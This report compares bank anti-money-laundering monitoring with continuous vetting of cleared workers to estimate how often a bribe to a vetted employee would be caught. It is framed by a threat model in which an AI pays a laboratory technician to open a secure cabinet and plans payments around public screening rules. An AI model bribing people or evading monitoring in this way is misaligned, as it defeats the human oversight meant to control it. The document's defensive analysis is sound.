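# Whether the low yield of bank anti-money-laundering screening predicts how well payments to a small vetted workforce would be detected

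## The two kinds of monitoring and the question that links them

The law requires banks to screen customers and transactions for suspected criminal money and report what they find. This is called anti-money-laundering (AML) monitoring. Banks screen billions of transactions, and by most published measures few of their reports lead to further action. Governments also monitor the much smaller number of people they trust with secrets, weapons or dangerous materials. They investigate these people before giving them access and keep checking their records afterwards, partly to find out whether someone is paying them. Does the bank system's poor record predict how often the smaller system would catch a bribe?

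In an invented case, a technician works in a secure laboratory where software runs most of the equipment, but one cabinet opens only for a person with the right badge. An outsider offers her $40,000 to open it during a night shift and walk away for ten minutes, and she agrees. She is allowed in the room, so nothing in the building looks odd, and the best remaining chance of catching her may be to spot the payment. The money has to reach her somehow, and somebody has to notice it, work out that it is wrong, and act before she opens the cabinet, or at least before she does it again.

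The case matters for AI because a system without a body may need a person at such a point, and could pay one. Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems without bodies could still make money and recruit human allies. Mehta and Deshkumar's *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) describes a marketplace where AI agents already hire people. How long AI would depend on human labour is disputed. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss AI that could maintain and expand its own factories, mines and power plants with every human gone. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median is fifty years. On either view, there may be years in which AI still needs people for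 some physical jobs and would have reason to bribe them.

### How banks screen for criminal money

The rules differ between countries, but the American process is a reasonable model. FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, a chapter of the manual for US bank examiners, describes it. The process begins with a transaction, such as a $12,000 transfer into the technician's account. The bank's software checks the transfer against rules, such as thresholds for cash or for transfers to and from certain places. More elaborate systems also compare it with the customer's own history and with the accounts of similar customers. If something stands out, the software raises an alert, which is an automatic flag that a person must review, not a finding of wrongdoing. A review can also start when bank staff notice something odd or the police make an inquiry.

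A bank employee then investigates the alert, using the account records, what the bank knows about the customer, and outside research tools. Many innocent events can trigger an alert. FFIEC's examples are an inheritance, a gift and a property sale, each of which can put an unusual sum into an ordinary account. If the reviewer finds no good explanation, a manager or committee decides whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), which a bank sends to a government financial intelligence unit when it suspects a crime. FFIEC calls this decision "an inherently subjective judgment". The bank has 30 days to file, or 60 if it cannot name a suspect, counted from when a review finds the activity suspicious, not from the alert.

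The bank's role mostly ends once it files the report. It does not have to determine what crime, if any, lies behind the money, which is law enforcement's job, and it must not tell the customer that it has filed. Guidance from the Federal Reserve and other agencies in October 2025 adds that a bank need not conduct a separate review afterwards to check whether the suspicious activity has continued.

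In the United States, the report goes to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million SARs that year, and 464 agencies can search the database that holds them. An investigator may read a report the week it arrives, find it years later while investigating someone else, or never read it.

Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, investigators with credible evidence against a particular person can also ask banks, through FinCEN, to look for that person's accounts and transactions. In fiscal 2025 they made 1,065 such requests about 6,883 subjects and got 64,259 positive responses, roughly nine per subject. A positive response means only that a bank found a match for someone the investigators already suspected. This is still a very different use of the same records, because a bank can look up a name it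 has been given even if it would struggle to pick one launderer out of millions of customers.

US regulators accept that no bank can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction, so examiners concentrate on whether the bank has sound procedures and follows them. According to FFIEC, examiners should not criticise a bank with a good process for a report it chose not to file, unless the failure to file is significant or there is evidence of bad faith. A bank can therefore pass its examination without anyone knowing what share of criminal payments it catches.

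### How a government monitors its vetted workforce

A vetted workforce is a group of people whom an employer has investigated before giving them sensitive access, and who have agreed to continued checks. Holders of US security clearances are an example. *Personnel Vetting*, from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), describes the first stages. The applicant fills in an electronic questionnaire, investigators run automated record checks and do fieldwork, and an adjudicator (the official who rules on clearances) decides whether to grant access.

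Continuous vetting, the second kind of monitoring, runs ongoing automated record checks on cleared people. It replaced an investigation repeated every five or ten years. DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* lists seven kinds of alert: terrorism, criminal activity, foreign travel, financial activity, credit, public records and eligibility. In an older description, DCSA was already running the criminal and terrorism checks but had yet to add suspicious financial activity. When an alert arrives, staff first judge whether it is valid and worth pursuing. If it is, investigators gather facts and adjudicators decide whether the person keeps access. DCSA can also work with the person to fix a problem before it grows.

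The steps are much the same as in a bank: records, an alert, a human review and a decision. But a bank passes its suspicion to somebody else, while an employer can act on it directly, for instance by taking the technician off the night shift. That may prevent the harm even if no prosecutor ever hears of her. A count of convictions will record most of a bank's reports as failures, and it can also miss a vetting system's successes.

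The two kinds of monitoring also use different information. The technician's bank sees every transfer into the account she holds there but does not know that she can open the cabinet. Her employer knows about her access but does not routinely see the account.

The two kinds of monitoring overlap, however. ClearanceJobs, a trade site for people with security clearances, reports that the government can see any of their transactions that a bank has flagged as suspicious under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law on AML reporting, as well as their cash transactions above $10,000 in a day. Where vetting relies on what banks have flagged, the employer also misses any payment the bank misses. Only other sources, such as credit records, foreign travel or a direct look at the account, can make up for that.

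### What it means for monitoring to work

"Yield" can mean any measure of useful results per unit of monitoring, and much of the confusion in this subject comes from mistaking one measure for another. Suppose the laboratory employs 2,000 people and four of them are taking bribes. The base rate, the share of the monitored population that is guilty, is then 0.2%. Suppose also that a monitoring system flags three of the four bribed workers and 40 of the 1,996 innocent ones.

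- Its sensitivity, the share of bribed workers that it flags, is 3 out of 4, or 75%.
- Its false-positive rate, the share of innocent people that it flags, is 40 out of 1,996, or about 2%.
- Its precision, the share of flags that turn out to be real cases, is 3 out of 43, or about 7%.

The system picked out most of the bribed workers, even though more than nine in ten of its flags are wrong. A system that flagged just one person, correctly, would have a precision of 100% but would miss three of the four bribed workers. The question about the technician concerns sensitivity, which cannot be determined from precision alone.

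Sensitivity can refer to the share of payments detected or the share of people detected. If the bribed technician receives her money in ten instalments and the system flags one of them, it has detected only a tenth of the payments but has still detected her. Sensitivity can therefore look far worse when counted by payment than by person, even for the same events.

False positives still do harm, and the harm differs between the two settings. For a bank, a mistaken alert mostly wastes a reviewer's time, and the customer may never hear of it. In a workforce, the people wrongly flagged are colleagues. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) described the resulting choice in screening employees for security threats, between stalling the careers of many loyal people and using scarce investigative effort to find the few real threats among them. An employer who wants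 to avoid both will be tempted to make the alarm less sensitive, and will then catch fewer bribes.

### The detection chain

A payment is caught only if it leaves a visible trace, a person or program flags the trace, somebody investigates the flag, and the investigation reaches the right answer. This report calls these four steps the detection chain, which is not a standard term in either field.

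Monitoring could miss the technician's $40,000 at any stage. If she receives it as cash and keeps it at home, or if it goes toward her brother's mortgage, there may be no record of it under her own name. If it goes into her account, there is a record, but the bank's rules may not flag it. FFIEC gives the example of a filter that reacts only to more than $10,000 of cash in a day, and so misses the common trick of depositing slightly less. If the bank does flag the money and files a SAR, the report may go unread among 4.8 million others. If an investigator does question her, she can say she inherited the money from an aunt, and the investigator may believe her because such explanations are sometimes true.

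The chance of being caught is the product of the chances at each step, where each figure counts only the payments that got through the step before:

P(caught) = P(trace) × P(flag, given a trace) × P(investigation, given a flag) × P(right answer, given an investigation)

If three of the steps each work 90% of the time and the fourth works 10% of the time, the chain catches about 7% of payments, whichever step is the weak one. Four steps that each work half the time catch about 6%. So a monitor can't tell from a low total where the problem is, and fixing the wrong step will bring almost no improvement. Missing traces require access to more records, missed flags require better rules, and unread flags require more investigators.

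This is also why the bank figure cannot be applied directly to the laboratory. If banks do badly because investigators have too many reports to read, a laboratory with a workforce of 2,000 might not have that problem at all, but it does have the same problem as banks if the cause is that criminals hide their money. Where yield means precision, a low figure may also partly reflect how few of the people screened are guilty, however well each step works.

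### Three possible answers

The low yield of bank screening may be a fair guide to how well payments to a vetted workforce would be detected. Both systems search financial records for suspicious activity and depend on people to sort a few real cases from many innocent ones, and vetting appears to rely partly on the banks' own flags. Banks have also done this for decades, on an enormous scale and with legal backing. On this view, anyone who expects a newer and smaller system to do much better needs to explain why.

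The bank record may instead be too pessimistic a guide to how well an employer would detect such payments. A bank must monitor millions of customers it knows little about, while an employer has a short list of people it has already investigated and who have consented to further checks. This is closer to a section 314(a) request than to ordinary screening, except that the list includes everyone with access, not just suspects. With so few people, the employer might be able to follow up every alert.

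The third possibility is that the bank record overstates how well payments to the workforce would be detected. Some of the payments banks catch are made by careless or hurried criminals. A capable AI trying to get the cabinet opened could study the published rules (the FFIEC manual is public) and plan the payment around them with more patience than most people have. Human launderers study the rules too, so the difference is one of degree, but it could be large.

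The last two answers can both be true. A small workforce could make investigation much more effective while a clever payer leaves much less useful traces, and the net effect on detection would depend on which change was larger.

Whether the low yield of bank screening predicts detection in a small vetted workforce depends on four differences between the settings. The first is the base rate, which may differ. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* describes insider spies as rare, but a payer who targets one laboratory could push its rate well above the usual level. The base rate affects precision directly, but affects sensitivity only through how people respond to false alarms. The second is knowledge of each person, which matters most after a flag, when someone has to judge whether the person's explanation is plausible. The third is data access,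 which determines how many payments leave a trace that the monitor can see. The fourth is whether the payer changes methods in response to the monitoring. Such a payer can make payments less likely to leave a visible trace or be flagged, and can also prepare a cover story.

No published study appears to compare the two settings directly. Measuring sensitivity would require knowing how many bribed workers went uncaught, and nobody knows that. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had not assessed the performance of continuous evaluation, the automated record checks at the core of continuous vetting. Wider research on insider threats has the same gap. As Greitzer (2013) explains, normal and malicious behaviour overlap a great deal and base rates are hard to find. The most rigorous way to test a detection model would be to use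 real cases with known answers, but such cases are rare.

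## What the bank figures measure

Nobody knows how many money launderers escape, so no published figure gives the sensitivity of bank monitoring, which is the share of launderers it catches. Critics rely on other ratios, most of them small enough to be mistaken for the chance of being caught. The best-known ones divide one amount of money by another, or one number of reports by another. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, call the current regime expensive and seemingly far from effective, but also say its efficacy is hard to measure.

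### The criminal money that authorities recover

The smallest figures give the amount authorities take from criminals as a share of what criminals are estimated to earn. According to Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025), published estimates of this share range from 0.1% to 1.1%.

The top of that range comes from Europol's *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016). Europol, the EU's police agency, asked national asset recovery offices what they had frozen and confiscated between 2010 and 2014. From the answers, it estimated that EU countries freeze or seize about €2.4 billion a year and finally confiscate about €1.2 billion. It calculated that these sums were 2.2% and 1.1% of the €110 billion that illicit markets in the EU generate each year, as estimated by the research institute Transcrime.

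Both the numerator and the denominator of that fraction are uncertain. Only 21 offices supplied figures for frozen assets, and 15 for confiscated ones. To estimate the EU total for frozen assets, Europol averaged each year's replies without the highest and lowest values, expressed the average as a share of GDP, and assumed the same share held in every country. The highest value was at least €4.4 billion in every year of the survey, and €9.1 billion in 2010, so a single reply always exceeded Europol's estimate for the entire EU. Europol may have had good reasons to exclude such an outlier, but including it would have put the frozen share at 4% or more.

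The percentage seized depends just as much on the estimate of criminal earnings. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimated in 2011 that crime had earned $2.1 trillion in 2009, or 3.6% of world GDP. Transcrime's estimate of €110 billion is 0.9% of the EU's GDP. If Europol had used UNODC's percentage, the same seizures would have come to about 0.5% of criminal earnings, not 2.2%. UNODC put the share seized worldwide at under 1%, and interest.co.nz gives UNODC's figure as 0.2%.

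The lowest figure in the range, 0.1%, comes from Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021). Pol compares about $3 billion recovered each year with an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds. He adds that compliance costs businesses more than $300 billion.

Newer estimates still leave the denominator uncertain. Agence Europe's *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion* describes a later EU report that puts the yearly profits of nine criminal markets between €92 billion and €188 billion and acknowledges that no fully reliable data exist. In June 2026, *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps*, in the IMF's F&D Magazine, still used the long-standing estimate that illicit finance amounts to 2–5% of world GDP.

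A seizure share measures how much money is seized, so even better data would not turn it into a person's chance of being caught. If a court jailed the technician after she had spent her $40,000, she would have been caught, but none of her bribe would have been recovered. If police found a suitcase of cash and never learned whose it was, the share would rise although nobody had been caught. Europol's numerator also includes everything the authorities froze, however they found it, so some of it may owe nothing to bank monitoring.

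### From alerts to reports to follow-up

The other well-known figures cover only what happens after a bank has noticed something. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute surveyed 19 of its member banks, each with about $50 billion or more in assets. Its summary, *Getting to Effectiveness*, reports that in 2017 these banks employed over 14,000 people on AML compliance, reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 SARs. That is about four SARs for every 100 alerts. The survey's best-known result is also 4%, but it concerns what law enforcement did with the SARs afterwards.

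The ratio of SARs to alerts is roughly the precision of the alerts as judged by bank staff. It is approximate because one SAR can cover several alerts. The staff rarely find out whether they were right, since they hand the case over when they file. The ratio excludes payments that never raised an alert.

The follow-up figure is the share of a bank's filed SARs that led law enforcement to come back to the bank with an inquiry. Only some of the 19 banks kept records of such inquiries, and the 4% is the median among those banks, so it doesn't mean that 4% of the 640,000 SARs led to an inquiry. A later Bank Policy Institute release nevertheless gives 4% as the share of all those SARs that led to "any follow-up". The survey cannot support that wording, because an investigator can find a SAR in FinCEN's database and use it without contacting the bank.

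The Bank Policy Institute (2024) describes itself as a research and advocacy group for banks, and banks would like lighter duties. In the same release, it complains that examiners push banks to investigate irrelevant matters. This is a reason to check how the institute words the result, though not to think that the banks miscounted their inquiries. In his 2018 Senate testimony, which also criticized the existing rules, Greg Baer gave a less precise figure, saying that agencies follow up in any way on fewer than 10% of SARs, and on close to none in certain categories.

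*The Role of Financial Information-Sharing Partnerships in the Disruption of Crime*, a 2017 paper from the British security think tank RUSI, gives an estimate by heads of financial intelligence units that 80–90% of reports have no value to active investigations. The estimate is not a count from case files. People often cite it as showing that 80–90% of reports are useless, but investigators may still use those reports in later cases. If the estimate is right, 10–20% of reports help a current investigation, which is several times the American 4%.

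Italy has better records on suspicious transaction reports, as SARs are generally called in Europe. Nazzari and Aziani (2025), in *From (Possible) Detection to Action*, combined data from several Italian institutions for 2009 to 2021. On average, one report in 16 contributed relevant information to criminal proceedings already under way, and one in 99 led to a new investigation. Counting only new investigations would therefore miss most of the reports' use. About 88% of the new proceedings concerned offences other than money laundering, such as fraud, loansharking and tax evasion, so counting only laundering cases would miss most of them.

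More recent Italian figures look better, though they may not measure the same thing. According to 9colonne's *Italy faces alarming money laundering threat*, the Guardia di Finanza, the Italian financial police, gave positive feedback on nearly 48,000 reports between 2023 and April 2025. Ursino's *That is why civil servants do not report possible offences* gives a record total of 162,000 reports for 2025, up 11.5% on the year before. At around 150,000 reports a year, about one report in seven would have received positive feedback. More than 84% of the positive feedback concerned reports rated high or medium-high risk. If such reports are a minority of the total, this would suggest that the rating works.

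All of these ratios have the same defect when used to estimate the chance of being caught. Their denominators include reports about innocent people, which investigators are right to drop. Suppose banks file 100 reports and the police follow up four, all of them about real criminals. The follow-up rate is 4%, but the police have investigated 80% of the reported criminals if five of the 100 reports are about criminals, and only 8% if 50 are.

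In an extreme case from the same Bank Policy Institute survey, the median rate of true matches was 0.00004% when the banks checked payments and accounts against the US sanctions list, and some banks found no sanctioned customers at all. This is probably because hardly anyone on the list banks openly at a large American bank, rather than because the banks can't match names.

### How investigators use the reports

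For *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), GAO surveyed 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies, including the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration. More than 72% had used bank reports in their work between 2015 and 2018. Investigators in that group most often found the reports useful for identifying new subjects or expanding an existing investigation. In 2018, agencies searched FinCEN's database in about 133,000 cases, 31% more than in 2014.

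This is hard to reconcile with the idea that 96% of SARs lead to nothing. A single SAR about the technician's $40,000 might not lead anyone to act, but if her employer suspected her a year later for another reason, an investigator who searched for her name would find the SAR.

GAO's 72% also has limits. It is a share of investigators, not of reports, so most reports could go unopened even if nearly every investigator relied on a few. The survey also covered the reports that banks must file on any cash transaction above $10,000, suspicious or not. It asked about federal agencies with good access, but GAO found that agencies without direct access may not know about the reports. In a separate review, *Bank Secrecy Act*, GAO recommended that the Justice Department work out how to collect better data on these reports from its own agencies. The share of American SARs that eventually help a case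 will remain unknown until someone collects that data.

### Whether more reports bring more convictions

If reports catch criminals, countries that file more of them might be expected to convict more launderers. Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025), in *Are Higher Suspicious Transaction Report Volumes Associated with More Future Money-Laundering Convictions?*, tested this on EU countries. They took the number of reports filed each year from 2006 to 2014 and the number of people convicted of money laundering up to 2016, both per 100,000 inhabitants. They then fitted an equation linking a year's reports to convictions one to five years later:

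log(convictions) = α + β × log(reports)

Convictions rise in proportion to reports if β is 1, and more slowly if it is below 1. With all countries and years pooled, the largest β was 0.49, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.72. At that value, a country-year with twice as many reports has about 40% more convictions. The link mostly remained after controlling for population, police numbers and the estimated size of the shadow economy.

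Pooling countries has a weakness, since they differ in their laws and in what they count as a report. The researchers therefore next compared each country only with itself over time. The link between reports and convictions became stronger, with β as high as 0.80, although it faded for convictions four or five years later. When they also controlled for changes common to all countries, β shrank and generally lost statistical significance. Reports per inhabitant had more than tripled in the average country between 2006 and 2014, and convictions had tended to rise over the same years. With this shared trend removed, the countries whose reporting grew fastest did not reliably convict more people.

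The researchers give an example in which reports and convictions grow together even though no report has led to a conviction. If banks always report 10% of all launderers and courts always convict 5% of all launderers, whatever the banks do, both totals grow when the number of launderers grows. Political pressure could have a similar effect by pushing banks to report more and prosecutors to charge more in the same years.

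The study's first version, *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?*, interpreted the result as a sign that the link was spurious. The later version warns only that the number of reports alone is an unreliable guide to future convictions. The milder reading is easier to defend. If financial intelligence units across Europe learned to use reports better in the same years, the control for common changes would remove that real benefit from the estimate along with the spurious trend.

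The researchers also had only 179 of 308 possible conviction figures, and they doubt that the gaps are random. Their main results count only laundering convictions, which according to the Italian evidence leaves out most of the new cases that reports start. Even a perfect estimate of β would describe only what happens when a country files more reports. The chance that a given launderer is caught could be high or low at any value of β.

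One explanation for a low β does apply to the technician's employer. Jensen and colleagues describe a model by the economist Előd Takáts in which banks that fear fines for filing too little file so many nearly worthless reports that the useful ones get lost. Compliance officers told the researchers that they call the nearly worthless ones "defensive reports". A laboratory that punished supervisors for every missed warning sign could create the same problem, even with only 2,000 people to watch.

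### Where on the chain the losses fall

The table sets each figure against the four steps of the detection chain: trace, flag, investigation and right answer.

| Figure | What it counts | Out of | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% (Europol, 2010–2014) | Money confiscated | Estimated criminal earnings | All four, plus a court order |
| About 4% (Bank Policy Institute, 2017) | SARs filed | Alerts reviewed | The end of the flag step |
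| Median of 4% (Bank Policy Institute, 2017) | SARs that drew an inquiry to the bank | SARs filed | The start of investigation |
| 80–90% (RUSI, 2017) | Reports of no use to active cases | Reports received | Investigation |
| 1 in 16 and 1 in 99 (Nazzari and Aziani, 2009–2021) | Reports that aided or opened a case | Reports filed | Investigation |

All the bank figures except the seizure shares start from an existing alert or report. The seizure shares also include money that left no trace, but their denominators are guesses. We can therefore learn a good deal from the bank figures about how people handle suspicions, but almost nothing about how many payments never raise suspicion.

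This makes it hard to tell how much of the low yield is due to overloaded investigators and how much to payments that screening can't detect. The criminologists Michael Levi and Peter Reuter noted in 2006 that agencies seriously follow up only a small proportion of reports. Jensen and colleagues quote them as writing that "the extent to which this is inherent or merely resource-constrained remains unclear". No later study appears to have settled the question.

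There is decent evidence that much is lost after banks flag suspicious activity. FinCEN received over 2.1 million SARs in 2018, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2019), and 4.8 million in fiscal 2025, which is too many to investigate properly. Many may not merit investigation. A lawyer writing in Adams & Reese's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* recalls that bank reports often described unusual but lawful conduct and left out facts that investigators needed. RUSI's *Expanding the Capability of Financial Information-Sharing Partnerships* credits partnerships between banks and police with reports that are more timely and more relevant to live cases, though the partnerships are small relative to the scale of financial crime.

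A small workforce could avoid much of this. The banks in the 2018 survey had about 2.36 million customers classed as high-risk, over a thousand times the laboratory's staff. An employer with 2,000 people could investigate every flag, but it would still face delays if it relied on the banks' reports. According to School of Banking's summary of the official figures for 2025, Italy's financial intelligence unit passed on 85.7% of its higher-risk reports within 30 days. That may be quick enough to build a case against a launderer, but the technician could open the cabinet in the first week.

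Some criminal money may never be flagged because it doesn't appear in the records that an ordinary bank screens. Levi and Reuter (2006), in *Money Laundering*, list methods that can keep it out of those records, including carrying cash abroad, buying valuables that are easy to move, and using underground banks. Nazzari and Aziani found that only 15% of the Italian financial police's money-laundering investigations originated from suspicious transaction reports. In some of the other 85%, the police may have started investigating before a bank could report anything. In others, the banks may have had no record of the activity or failed to notice it.

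Banks do sometimes fail to notice laundering. Nazzari and Reuter (2025) review the wider evidence in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* and conclude that major banks have repeatedly failed to meet their obligations. Laundering would be expected to become harder or more expensive if launderers ran a serious risk of losing their money, but they find no sign that it has. They do find, however, that the system helps police act against criminal enterprises.

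A bribe may be easier to hide than the money in these studies. A drug ring that takes in millions in cash will struggle to spend it without using a bank at some point. The technician has only $40,000 to hide, and she could spend it on groceries, restaurant meals and petrol over a couple of years while her salary built up untouched. Her bribe could therefore be less likely than a launderer's money to leave a trace, even if every later step of detection worked better.

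Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of bribes leave a trace, that monitoring flags half of those, and that investigators judge correctly every flag they review. An employer that reviews 4% of the flags would catch one bribe in 200, and reviewing every flag would raise that to one in eight. That is 25 times as many, but the employer would still miss seven bribes in eight. To catch more, it would have to see more of the payments or flag more of those it sees.

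## What the base-rate arithmetic implies

An employer that investigates every flag has to tell the bribed workers from the innocent ones, and the innocent ones will usually outnumber them. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives the proportions. If s is the sensitivity, q the false-positive rate and π the base rate, then

precision = (s × π) / (s × π + q × (1 − π))

The numerator is the share of the monitored population that is both guilty and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share that is innocent and flagged.

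An invented employer has 5,000 cleared workers, five of whom take bribes, for a base rate of 0.1%. Its monitoring has a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 2%. On average it flags three of the five bribed workers and about 100 of the 4,995 innocent ones, so its precision is 3 out of 103, or about 3%. An invented bank has 10 million customers, one in 1,000 of whom is laundering money, and its monitoring has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate. It flags 6,000 launderers and 199,800 innocent customers, so its precision across 205,800 flags is also about 3%.

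Population size doesn't appear in the formula for precision, the share of flags that are correct. Pollanen (2025) notes in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, a mathematical paper on mass screening, that precision stays the same in a larger population as long as the number of guilty people grows in proportion. So screening a small workforce will not produce a higher share of correct flags just because the workforce is small.

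Computer security has the same problem. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that software for spotting intruders needs a low false-positive rate as well as high sensitivity, and it is still unclear how low that rate must be.

### What a small workforce makes affordable

If each flag takes an investigator two working days, the employer's 103 flags would take 206 days, or about one person's working year, while the bank would need 2,000 investigators. Both need one investigator for every 5,000 people they monitor, so the cost per person is the same. But the employer would pay only one salary in total, which is very little for guarding dangerous material, while the bank would pay 2,000, mostly to investigate customers who have done nothing wrong.

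The employer could also spend more to raise its sensitivity. If it loosened its rules until they flagged 80% of bribed workers and 16% of innocent ones, it would have about 800 flags a year and need eight investigators. A bank that did the same would need 16,000, more than the 14,000 AML compliance staff at all 19 banks in the 2018 survey combined. The main statistical advantage of a small workforce is probably that the employer can investigate many more false alarms per bribe caught.

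At the extreme, the employer could investigate everyone. Llama 3.3 70B came close to doing this in *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on simulated insider threats. It escalated 41 people and had a baseline false-positive rate of 81.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 escalated three people and had a rate of 2.1%, yet the two models' final verdicts had the same F1 score, a measure that combines precision and sensitivity. *OrgForge-IT* treats Llama's result as disqualifying, which seems right for a large company. But an employer worried about the 50 people who can open one cabinet might sensibly investigate all 50, without using software to choose among them.

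Workers' consent may also let an employer monitor more kinds of data than a bank can, but adding indicators without raising the threshold for a flag can produce many more false flags. In an example from Pollanen, a system tracks 1,000 indicators, an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one, and the system flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person matches five on average, and only about one in 4,400 reaches 15, so a workforce of 5,000 would produce about one false flag. If the employer doubled the indicators to 2,000 and kept the threshold at 15, the same calculation would give about 420 false flags.

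Raising the threshold to 23 would bring the false flags back down to one or two, but the system would then miss more bribed workers unless they also matched many of the new indicators. More data therefore helps only if it is related to bribery. Pollanen's most pessimistic results depend on calling a system unreliable once it is almost certain to flag at least one innocent person. That standard is too strict for an employer who can investigate a hundred people.

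### Adding a second review

Suppose the hypothetical employer passes its 103 flags to a second reviewer, who recognises 80% of the bribed workers among them and wrongly suspects 5% of the innocent ones. On average, 2.4 bribed workers and five innocent ones remain suspects. Precision rises from 3% to about 32%, but overall sensitivity falls from 60% to 48% (60% × 80%).

Each independent stage multiplies the odds of guilt by s/q, which is 30 for the first stage and 16 for the second. The odds start at 1 to 999 and end at 480 to 999. A third independent stage as good as the second would raise precision to about 88% but reduce overall sensitivity to 38%.

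Doctors often use tests in this way. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, a paper on tropical diseases, gives the example of HIV, where a highly sensitive first test picks out possible cases and a more specific second test confirms them. The second test can be expensive because few people need it. An employer could likewise start with automated record checks and closely investigate only the people those checks flag. The National Research Council thought that combining techniques like this might help identify major security risks, but it found no serious studies of the approach.

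The 32% depends on the two stages making their mistakes independently. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* explains that medical researchers commonly assume this because it simplifies the mathematics and because test manufacturers typically don't report how their tests' errors are related. Without that assumption, each product needs an extra term. In the notation used here, the formulas in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, become:

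overall sensitivity = s₁ × s₂ + c(guilty)

overall false-positive rate = q₁ × q₂ + c(innocent)

Each c is a covariance, which is zero if the stages err independently and positive if they tend to make the same mistakes.

A second check clears fewer innocent people when it makes the same mistakes as the first. If a worker inherits money from an aunt, the software flags the deposit because it is unusual, and a reviewer who looks only at the same bank statement may find it just as odd. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives data on 1,309 patients who took the same bowel cancer test twice. The first test was wrongly positive for 129 of the 1,299 patients without cancer. If the errors had been independent, about 11 of those 129 would have tested positive again, but 63 did. Two different kinds of check should share fewer false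 positives than one test used twice, but they probably still share some.

Shared blind spots about guilty people can raise overall sensitivity above 48%, because some of the people the reviewer would miss have already been missed by the first stage. For example, if neither stage can recognise a bribe that goes to a worker's brother, the first stage doesn't flag the worker and the reviewer never sees her. Overall sensitivity still cannot exceed the first stage's 60%, however good the review. If the two stages agreed in every case that reached the second, the second review would achieve nothing, leaving sensitivity at 60% and precision at 3%.

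The second check can find people the first missed only if it also covers workers the first did not flag. If a flag from either check were enough to start an investigation, two independent checks with sensitivities of 60% and 80% would together catch 92% of bribed workers. If the more sensitive check caught everyone the other did, the two together would catch only 80%. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* points out that a test that tends to agree with an earlier one is less sensitive among the people the earlier one missed. This may have happened in the bowel cancer data, where the first test caught nine of ten cancers and the repeat also missed the tenth, but one patient is very little evidence.

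A second stage helps an employer most when it uses different information from the first. If the employer waits for a bank to report a worker and then asks that bank for her statements, both stages rely on the same source. An interview, or a check of whether the aunt's estate exists, would add more.

### How many workers are taking bribes

The 0.1% base rate was invented, and nobody knows the real one. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of bribed workers among the 5,000. Sensitivity is 60% after one stage and 48% after two in every row.

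| Bribed workers | True flags | False flags | Precision after one stage | Precision after two independent stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 100 | 0.6% | 9% |
| 5 | 3 | 100 | 3% | 32% |
| 50 | 30 | 99 | 23% | 83% |

If one worker is bribed instead of five, only about one flag in 170 is correct, but the chance of catching that worker is the same. The employer also can't work out the base rate by counting flags, because it can expect 101 flags with one bribed worker and 103 with five, and chance alone could easily move either total by ten.

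Vetting should lower the base rate, since investigators try to keep out people likely to betray their employer. The National Research Council thought the base rate of major security threats in American security agencies was almost certainly far below 1%, even if there were ten times as many as the press had reported. It counted one major spy caught in the FBI, out of perhaps 100,000 agents in the bureau's history. Lesser offences, such as the council's example of telling a partner something classified, are probably more common. A worker who would never sell secrets to a foreign state might still leave a cabinet open for $40,000 if she thought it harmless.

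Past rates may also be a poor guide when a payer needs particular people. There seem to be no data on this, but a payer who wants one cabinet opened will approach only the few of the 5,000 workers who can open it. If there are 50 of them and one accepts, the base rate in that group is 2%, a hundred times the rate in the whole workforce. The same first-stage monitoring would then have a precision of about 38% within the group, instead of 0.6%.

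A small population improves precision if the payer needs a fixed number of people and the employer knows which group they must come from. This qualifies a criticism the National Research Council made of the Webster Commission, which had reviewed FBI security. The commission wanted to polygraph only the staff who might pose the greatest risk, and said this would minimise false positives. The council replied that fewer tests would mean fewer false positives in total, but that each positive result would be just as likely to be wrong. That is correct if the selected staff are no more likely to be spies than anyone else. If the commission had selected a group with a higher proportion of spies, a positive result would have been more likely to be correct.

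### The polygraph calculation

The best-known example of this arithmetic in a vetted workforce comes from the National Research Council, which imagined 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, all taking a polygraph test. The council assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and considered this more generous than the evidence allowed. It then calculated the results for two thresholds.

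| Threshold | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Set to avoid false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 5% |

The second threshold has ten times the precision of the first, but it misses eight of the ten spies. It correctly classifies over 99.5% of the employees, which is still less than the 99.9% that a test would achieve by passing everybody.

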